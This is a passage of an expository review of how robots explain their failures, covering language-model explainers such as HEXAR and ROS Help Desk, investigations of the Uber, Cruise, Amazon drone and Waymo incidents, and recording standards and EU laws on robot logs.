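The test robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, and its five explainers used different methods. The planning and navigation explainers were language models, and the navigation explainer read Nav2's logs after a filter had removed repetitive lines. The speech explainer filled in a sentence template because it covered only one failure, an utterance that timed out. The explainer for asking a person for help used a causal model to work out what would have had to be different for that skill to succeed. The explainer for the robot's pizza recommendations found the ingredient that most influenced the choice.

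In one test, the robot was supposed to fetch a coffee, but it was plugged into its charger, which switches off autonomous driving. Because the navigation skill had failed, the selector chose the navigation explainer without having to interpret the question. The explainer answered, "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation."

Love and colleagues also tested a version without the selector, in which all five explainers answered and a language model merged their answers. For the same situation, this version named the charger but added that the plan was wrong because the robot had tried to go straight to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen. The planner's explainer had reported a mistake that wasn't in the plan, and the merging step kept it. A user who believed the plan was wrong might waste time rewording the request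 when the robot only needed unplugging.

### What the test of HEXAR showed

The researchers deliberately produced 20 situations on the robot in a studio apartment. For example, they put obstacles in its way, lowered the time limit for speech, or inserted a faulty plan. They recorded each situation with three different instructions to the robot and asked three questions about each recording, from "What happened?" to more specific ones. This gave 180 explanations for each of three methods:

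| Method | Named the true cause | Included false information | Fully accurate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| One model with all the data | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |

An answer was fully accurate if it named the true cause and contained nothing false. The single model and the combined explainers scored almost the same on this measure, but the single model often missed the cause, while the combined explainers usually found it and then added something false. So the specialised explainers seem to help mainly with finding the cause, and the selector with excluding false ones.

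The test didn't include a version that selected the relevant data and gave it to one general model, as RACCOON does, so it doesn't show how much of HEXAR's lead depends on having separate explainers. A simpler system might achieve most of that lead.

The single model did about as well as HEXAR on planning and navigation, where HEXAR's own explainers are language models. It fell behind mainly on asking a person for help, which accounted for 8 of the 20 situations, so the gap would probably have been smaller in a test with fewer of them. All three methods ran on phi4, a small language model that fits on a home graphics card. A much stronger model might be hindered less by having to read all the data at once.

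Three co-authors marked the answers independently, without knowing which method had produced each one, and disagreed on only about 1% of the marks. This is reasonably reassuring, although the length of an answer could have revealed its method. A larger concern is that the test suited the system, because each situation had one cause in one module and this version of HEXAR always chooses one explainer. It chose the right one in 179 of 180 cases. If the hallway robot had lost its position and also failed to fold its arm, the owner would probably have heard about only one fault.

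Faults between modules are another gap. If a naming mismatch cut localisation off from the laser, navigation would fail for lack of a position, and the selector would choose the navigation explainer. Its answer might correctly state that navigation had no position, but that would only describe where the problem became visible. The navigation explainer's instructions included a long list of problems that can appear in the logs, so the test shows that it recognises problems its developers expected, which are probably easier to recognise than unexpected ones.

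Love and colleagues also didn't test any users, although an accurate explanation doesn't help an owner who doesn't understand it. They leave user studies to future work.

### Assistants for developers

A developer can ask more technical questions and check the answers. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) presents a chat tool for people with any level of ROS experience. One program monitors the log messages that ROS nodes publish. Another checks the camera and laser data for missing or invalid readings, since a sensor can fail without any node logging an error. When either program finds a problem, the tool notifies the user, who can ask a language model about it. The model can run diagnostic tools, read source code and search a database of earlier errors. It also adjusts its language to the user's experience, for example by explaining to a beginner what a node is.

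Researchers tested ROS Help Desk and ROSA, the assistant it builds on, by disturbing a simulated robot in seven ways. They dropped, delayed or corrupted the data from its laser or camera, or crashed a node. ROS Help Desk reported all seven problems unprompted, while ROSA found only two, even when the researchers asked it about errors in the data. ROS Help Desk's monitors are designed to detect this kind of disturbance, so its perfect score mostly confirms that they work.

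Diagnosis was harder. Over five reports per fault, the tool scored 97% for naming the affected topic and 89% for the type of error, but only 51% for backing a hypothesis with test results and 18% for identifying the true cause. The last figure may be unfairly low, because the true cause was a program that the researchers had installed to disturb the data, and ordinary robots don't have that fault. Another language model marked the more open-ended criteria, including the use of test results and the true cause. Three people who use ROS every day rated the tool 4 out of 5 on average, but three people are too few to establish whether it saves developers time.

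Understanding how a robot's software fits together is not the main obstacle for language models. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), GPT-4.1, the weakest model tested, correctly answered 95% of questions about ROS 2 systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all of them right.

They have more trouble working out what a possible fault would do to the robot's behaviour. Dan gave four current models a list of possible causes for each of 94 faulty versions of a simulated robot's navigation software. The models couldn't see the code, but they got measurements of the robot that, taken together, only the true cause could produce. They named the right cause in 27 to 38 of the 94 tasks. When they also got the simulator's prediction of the measurements for every possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94. When the models made these predictions themselves,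 their results did not detectably improve.

In one task from an earlier set, in which the model chose its own measurements, the software had two faults. The robot steered too weakly, and the code was missing a line that slows the robot while it turns. Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the missing line was unlikely to be a cause because the robot's top speed on a straight was 0.6 metres per second, exactly the rated limit. But another line further on also limits the speed, so the robot would have reached 0.6 metres per second with or without the fault. A developer who didn't know about the other line would probably have accepted the model's reasoning.

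(The marking was strict. More than half of the 94 tasks had two faults, and an answer had to name both, even if one of them was harmless by itself.)

*SPINE* (Ham, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that helps repair two real two-armed robots, which people control remotely. The agent first builds a profile of the robot while the robot is working properly. After a failure, it compares the robot with this profile, edits the software, and guides a person through physical repairs one step at a time. For example, a missing camera image could come from a wrong identification number in a settings file, an unplugged cable, or both.

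The researchers introduced faults in 12 scenarios. Beginners using SPINE fixed all of them on both robots. A comparison group using Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, fixed 76% on one robot and 99% on the other. SPINE also reduced the mean time from about 15 to 10 minutes on the first robot and from 12.5 to 8 on the second, not counting the time to build the profile. Each scenario had only three SPINE runs.

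SPINE can close a case only if the robot runs after the latest repair and passes every check the agent was able to carry out. This is a much better test than asking a model whether it is sure. But the robot normally has to run for only 10 seconds, so an occasional fault, like the map crash that depends on when a laser scan arrives, could easily go unnoticed.

### Shorter answers and answers for one person

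An owner who already knows that the robot can't drive while it charges doesn't need the full explanation every time. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, keep a list of what the robot has explained to each user and when. They estimate the probability that the user still remembers an item as

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is the time since the explanation and $\lambda$ sets how fast people forget. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 per day (an invented value), the probability is 70% after a week and 22% after 30 days.

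In the version that worked best, a language model first writes a full explanation. The software then searches the user's list for related items, and only if it finds any does a second step shorten the text. The researchers simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, 140 for each setting:

| Time since the first conversation | Length saved on a familiar topic | Length saved on a new topic |
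|---|---|---|
| One week | 39% | 3% |
| One month | 26% | 4% |

A simpler version gave the model the user's whole list and had it write the answer in a single step. After a week, this version shortened explanations of familiar topics by 66% and of new topics by 65%, so it also left out details that the user had never heard. The version that worked best found only about half of the relevant items, but repeating something the user has heard is a better mistake than leaving out something new.

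*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ontology, a formal store of facts and the logical relations between them. The robot inspects computer parts with a person. It records how long each run took, how many steps it had, and how often the robot was unsure and left a part to the person. Logical rules then determine which of two runs was faster or cheaper, and whether each was typical.

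Text taken directly from the ontology is accurate but nearly unreadable. For 153 pairs of runs, the most detailed version averaged 1,789 words. A language model reduced the average to 132 words and made the text much easier to read, according to a standard readability formula.

Neither study provides much evidence on whether a robot can explain itself truthfully. Gebellí and colleagues checked a tenth of their explanations by hand and found them truthful, but they had given the model a selected description of the cause. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured whether the short text kept its meaning by comparing how often each word occurred in the two versions. That measure treats "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" as identical, so it can't detect a reversed comparison, which is probably the worst mistake such a summary could contain. Neither study had people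 use the explanations.

### Fluent explanations that are false

The main risk of all these systems is a false explanation that sounds right. If 7% of HEXAR's answers contained something false in a home, as they did in its evaluation, an owner who asked ten questions a week would get about three such answers a month and couldn't identify them from the wording. In the military simulation in *The Journey or the Destination*, an explanation kept people's trust stable even when the robot's detour ended badly, so a false explanation could well preserve unwarranted trust in the robot.

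Software can detect some false answers by comparing them with the robot's records. For example, HEXAR had stored the robot's plan, so software could have checked the claim that the plan skipped the kitchen and removed it. RACCOON makes false answers less likely by giving the model a short summary of the relevant facts before it answers. A fixed sentence, such as the one HEXAR uses for speech, is safer still, but it can explain only the failure its developer wrote it for.

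Records are less help when an answer states a true fact that wasn't the cause. Suppose a person is standing in the hallway, and person detection correctly logs this, but the robot stopped because its arm hadn't folded. The answer "I stopped because there is a person in front of me" would match the log. To refute it, an engineer has to find out what the robot would have done without the person. The engineer can change the module's output and run the task again, or simulate each possible cause, which made a large difference in Dan's test. Simulation only works if the simulator reproduces the fault, and accurate simulations of home hallways are rare.

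An answer, like a display, can accurately report what the robot detected even when the detection is wrong. If person detection has mistaken a coat for a person, "I stopped because my camera detected a person" is a better answer than "I stopped for a person". An owner who knows that the house is empty can guess from the first answer what happened.

The owner can often test an explanation more easily than any software can. If the explanation is that the charger kept the robot from moving, the owner can unplug it and ask for the coffee again. If the robot still doesn't move, the explanation was at least incomplete. One successful trip doesn't prove the explanation, because the fault may have cleared by itself. Because the owner can run this kind of test, an explanation that names something the owner can change is more useful than one that doesn't, even if both are true.

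A system should also be able to report when it lacks the information to answer. HEXAR selected the wrong explainer once, when a user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. The planner had left out a step, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, which reported that it didn't have enough information. Love and colleagues rightly count this as a failure, but that answer would do less harm than one citing a made-up obstacle.

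### Whether an answer after the event is real-time information

For a person beside a robot, information is real-time if it arrives while the behaviour is still happening and the person can still act on it. Most of these systems don't meet that standard. REFLECT analyses a task after it has ended. In the test of HEXAR, the researchers played back recordings and then asked about them.

Despite its speed, HEXAR may be too slow for live spoken explanations. It takes 1.73 seconds on average to produce an answer, and its twelve-word answer about the charger takes another 4.8 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute, a comfortable speed for listening. Even if the hallway robot's owner asked at the very start of Nav2's five-second wait, a reply of that length would end after 6.5 seconds, when the robot had already moved on. With the single model, it would end after nearly 13 seconds. The ontology-based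 system takes 10 to 20 seconds just to write its text, and its most detailed explanations then take nearly a minute to read aloud.

Timing matters less if the robot stays where it is. If it is on its charger, an answer that takes ten seconds still gives the owner time to act. RACCOON is better suited to questions about a stationary robot than a system that analyses finished tasks, because RACCOON's modules report their current state.

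With a system that answers questions, the owner has to notice the problem and ask. A person in the living room may not know that the robot has stopped, and a person in front of a robot that keeps driving after a cancel request has no time to ask questions. ROS Help Desk has two monitors that run live and raise an alert without waiting for a question. Its language model is used afterwards, when the user wants to know more.

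## Accident investigations and recording requirements

When a robot kills or injures someone, official investigators may trace the failure using recordings and design documents that users never get. The best-documented cases involve self-driving cars, which are robots with many modules. Perception finds and classifies objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning determines how the car steers and brakes.

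### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

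| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
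| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

Two design rules explain the predictions. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of the woman's movement across the road. It also assigned each type of object a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Even a stable classification, if wrong, would therefore probably not have led the software to predict that she would keep crossing. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't accounted for people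 who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers added the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely.

The software's braking limits show how late the correct prediction came. It could brake at up to $a = 7$ m/s² and increase its braking by at most $j = 5$ m/s³. From a speed $v$, the stopping distance within those limits is

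$$d = \frac{va}{j} - \frac{a^3}{6j^2} + \frac{1}{2a}\left(v - \frac{a^2}{2j}\right)^2$$

At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), this gives 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop even without the wait, though braking at once would have reduced the impact speed.

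The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. By then the system's wait had started, and its alert was still most of a second away. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction then, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

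The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Two nodes that publish speed commands on one topic create a similar problem. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with its own system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its revised software also avoided the crash, by braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Each company simulated its own system, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the results are better evidence of what the car lacked than of how well either system would work on the road.

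The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A method that could attribute the accident to only one module would probably have identified perception or prediction, and would have missed the disabled brakes and the distracted operator.

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked without the earlier delay. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020.

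### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the taxi's data for Cruise, which published the analysis with large parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

The taxi's software had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before that, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the software identified her only intermittently. The taxi finally braked because something occupied the road ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. The software then chose its next manoeuvre as follows:

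1. The collision detection system registered an impact and used the latest tracking data to work out which part of the taxi had been hit.
2. The laser sensors used for tracking had only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.
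4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane had the wrong label on its map, so the software didn't accept the position.
5. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 mph.
6. One rear wheel turned differently from the others because of the trapped pedestrian. The software detected the mismatch and stopped the taxi, without recognising the cause.

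Exponent named the side-impact error as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have prevented that movement. An investigator who blamed the earliest error would arguably choose the map, which was wrong before the taxi reached the junction. The choice of root cause matters for repairs because correcting only the map would probably have prevented the dragging on this street, but the side-impact error could still have caused a taxi to move after a collision elsewhere.

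*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined this analysis with a law firm's report on Cruise's response and reached a harsher judgement. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but emphasised that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman replied that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions, and that this one had seen the pedestrian stop in traffic and the Nissan hit her. The two accounts agree closely on what the software did but disagree about the standard it should have met, and no recording could resolve that disagreement.

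Cruise filed a recall in November 2023 for a fault that, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after it hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground. California had already suspended the company's permit for driverless cars, partly because officials believed Cruise had concealed that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

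### Drones that shut down in the air

The official finding on a more recent crash also involves one module acting on another's mistake. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon. According to the NTSB record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the probable cause of one crash was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

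Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports, based on NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, that faulty laser readings caused the software to register the drones as landed. The software then shut down the propellers, in one case 217 feet up. That shutdown is correct after a landing, but to someone on the ground, the crash would have looked like a motor or battery failure.

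The reason for the faulty readings is less certain. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

An experimental aircraft with eight lift motors crashed in a similar way in 2019. The NTSB found that strong vibration had triggered the aircraft's ground-sensing system, and the autopilot then slowed the rotors in mid-air. In both cases, a second, independent check that the aircraft was on the ground might have prevented the crash.

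### A correct question and a wrong answer

Software can also hand a decision to a person who then makes the mistake. According to the NTSB, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. A parent at the roadside would probably have concluded that the car couldn't recognise a school bus, but the exchange with the remote worker shows that it had at least identified what it needed to check.

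This doesn't explain Waymo's other school bus violations. The company had already issued a software fix in late 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that, according to the regulator, most reported incidents happened after the fix.

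### What investigators could see and onlookers couldn't

A witness in Tempe could have seen that the car didn't brake, but not that its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The video was misleading too, because she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But when police recreated the scene at night, the driver could see an officer with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

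Uber's log alone wouldn't have been enough for the NTSB's investigation. It showed that the system predicted "stationary" after most changes of classification, but the NTSB needed Uber's design rules to explain why. Investigators also needed records from outside Uber's software. They checked Uber's data against the car's movements around the impact, which the Volvo's own modules had stored. Exponent, by contrast, relied on information from Cruise and couldn't guarantee that it was complete.

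Cruise's dealings with officials show that a video explains little by itself. Its staff planned to play the full recording to regulators without mentioning the dragging, leaving them to notice it themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the recording properly. A clear copy would have shown the taxi setting off again and dragging the pedestrian, but not the side-impact error or the mislabelled map that caused it.

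Useful information can also fail to reach the people who need it. Koopman notes that the remote workers who connected to the taxi seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out early the next morning.

### What a few accidents can't show

These investigations are the strongest evidence that interactions between modules can kill or injure people, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and one death isn't enough to tell on how many of those trips the software lost track of a person who was not in the car's path. Since September 2016, Uber's cars had also been in 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car.

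Severe accidents are also a biased sample of robot failures. A household robot that stops in a hallway every day will never prompt a federal investigation, although its faults may matter more to most owners. Investigators can also explain only what was recorded. If the Tempe car had stored only its speed and steering, the NTSB would have had good evidence about the operator and very little about the software, and might reasonably have put even more weight on the operator's role in the crash.

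### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, to store sensor data and the robot's internal states for investigators. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that such a record would let an investigator discover exactly why a robot made a wrong decision, but this is too optimistic. The data from Uber's fatal 2018 crash showed when the software's classification changed, but a list of classifications can't explain why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

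Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder stores what the sensors measured, what the robot commanded its motors to do, what the motors actually did, and what the robot decided, all with the date and time. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. (The draft also suggests that a robot could use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledges that this would break the one-way rule.)

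For an investigator, the most valuable field in a robot's log holds a code for each decision and the reason for it. An entry such as "pull over: side impact" in the Cruise taxi's log would have pointed to the central error within minutes. For the hallway robot, the entry "wait five seconds: no route" would let an investigator rule out the microphone and the arm as causes.

But the draft makes that field optional. It requires little more in the records of the robot's operation than the time and a checksum, a number used to check whether the data have changed. A manufacturer could comply without recording a single decision. The checksum is a simple kind that detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. This is a serious weakness if the manufacturer has a reason to hide something.

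The draft also has no standard field for messages between modules, so an engineer investigating a deadlock would still need the kind of message recording or trace that developers use. Manufacturers can easily fill this gap by adding their own fields.

### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard for measuring how transparent a robot is. In their paper on the draft standard, Winfield, Booth and colleagues describe levels from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, a good manual meets level 1 and interactive training meets level 2. At level 3, the robot can explain what it has just done, and at level 4, it can explain what it would do in a situation the user describes. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user. Separate scales are sensible because a robot that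 records excellent data for investigators may still explain nothing to its owner.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many robots, though not cars or aircraft. Machines designed to operate with some autonomy must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. They must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. A version log is useful when a fault appears after an update, as it did on Amazon's drones. The regulation requires these records so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to the authorities, but it doesn't give the owner of a stationary robot a right to an explanation.

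The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A robot's software may count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a machine that needs an outside assessment. The duties for such products were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

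Under either law, a log could meet the recording requirement without showing why an accident happened. For example, it could record when the robot stopped but not which module requested the stop.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The Tempe investigation depended on intrusive recordings, including video of an employee's face and records of what she was streaming. Their use seems justified after a death. In a home, similar recordings would capture children, visitors and private conversations every day. The draft standard for the ethical black box has fields for camera images, sound clips and the text people type to the robot.

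The most private data also take up the most space, so a manufacturer has two reasons to store less of them. To use invented numbers, suppose the hallway robot writes a 200-byte decision record and saves a 100-kilobyte image every second. The draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which doubles their size. A day of decisions then takes up about 17 megabytes and a day of images about 17 gigabytes. The robot could keep its decisions for months and delete its images after a few minutes unless something goes wrong.

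An event-triggered recorder saves data only if the robot detects that something has gone wrong. The Volvo's restraint system treated a loss of 7 mph within one second as a sudden deceleration. In Tempe, the car slowed from 39 to 37 mph in the 0.7 seconds between the fatal impact and the operator's braking, so a recorder with that trigger could have missed the impact. Similarly, a robot that mistakes a person for a coat wouldn't save the images, because it wouldn't detect its mistake.

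Recording can also fail to improve safety because nobody looks at the recordings. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely checked the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

Trade secrecy limits what others can learn from an accident. The public version of the Cruise analysis leaves out the software's version number and most of the section on what the software perceived just before the impact. Koopman could still reconstruct the main events, but another manufacturer couldn't check whether its own collision detection has the same weakness. Giving an independent investigator full access and publishing an account of each module's decisions would keep most of the source code secret and still let competitors learn from the mistake.

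A button on a home robot that saves the last few minutes of images and messages would avoid much of the conflict between recording and privacy. The owner would decide when to keep a recording, such as when they see the robot stop for no apparent reason.
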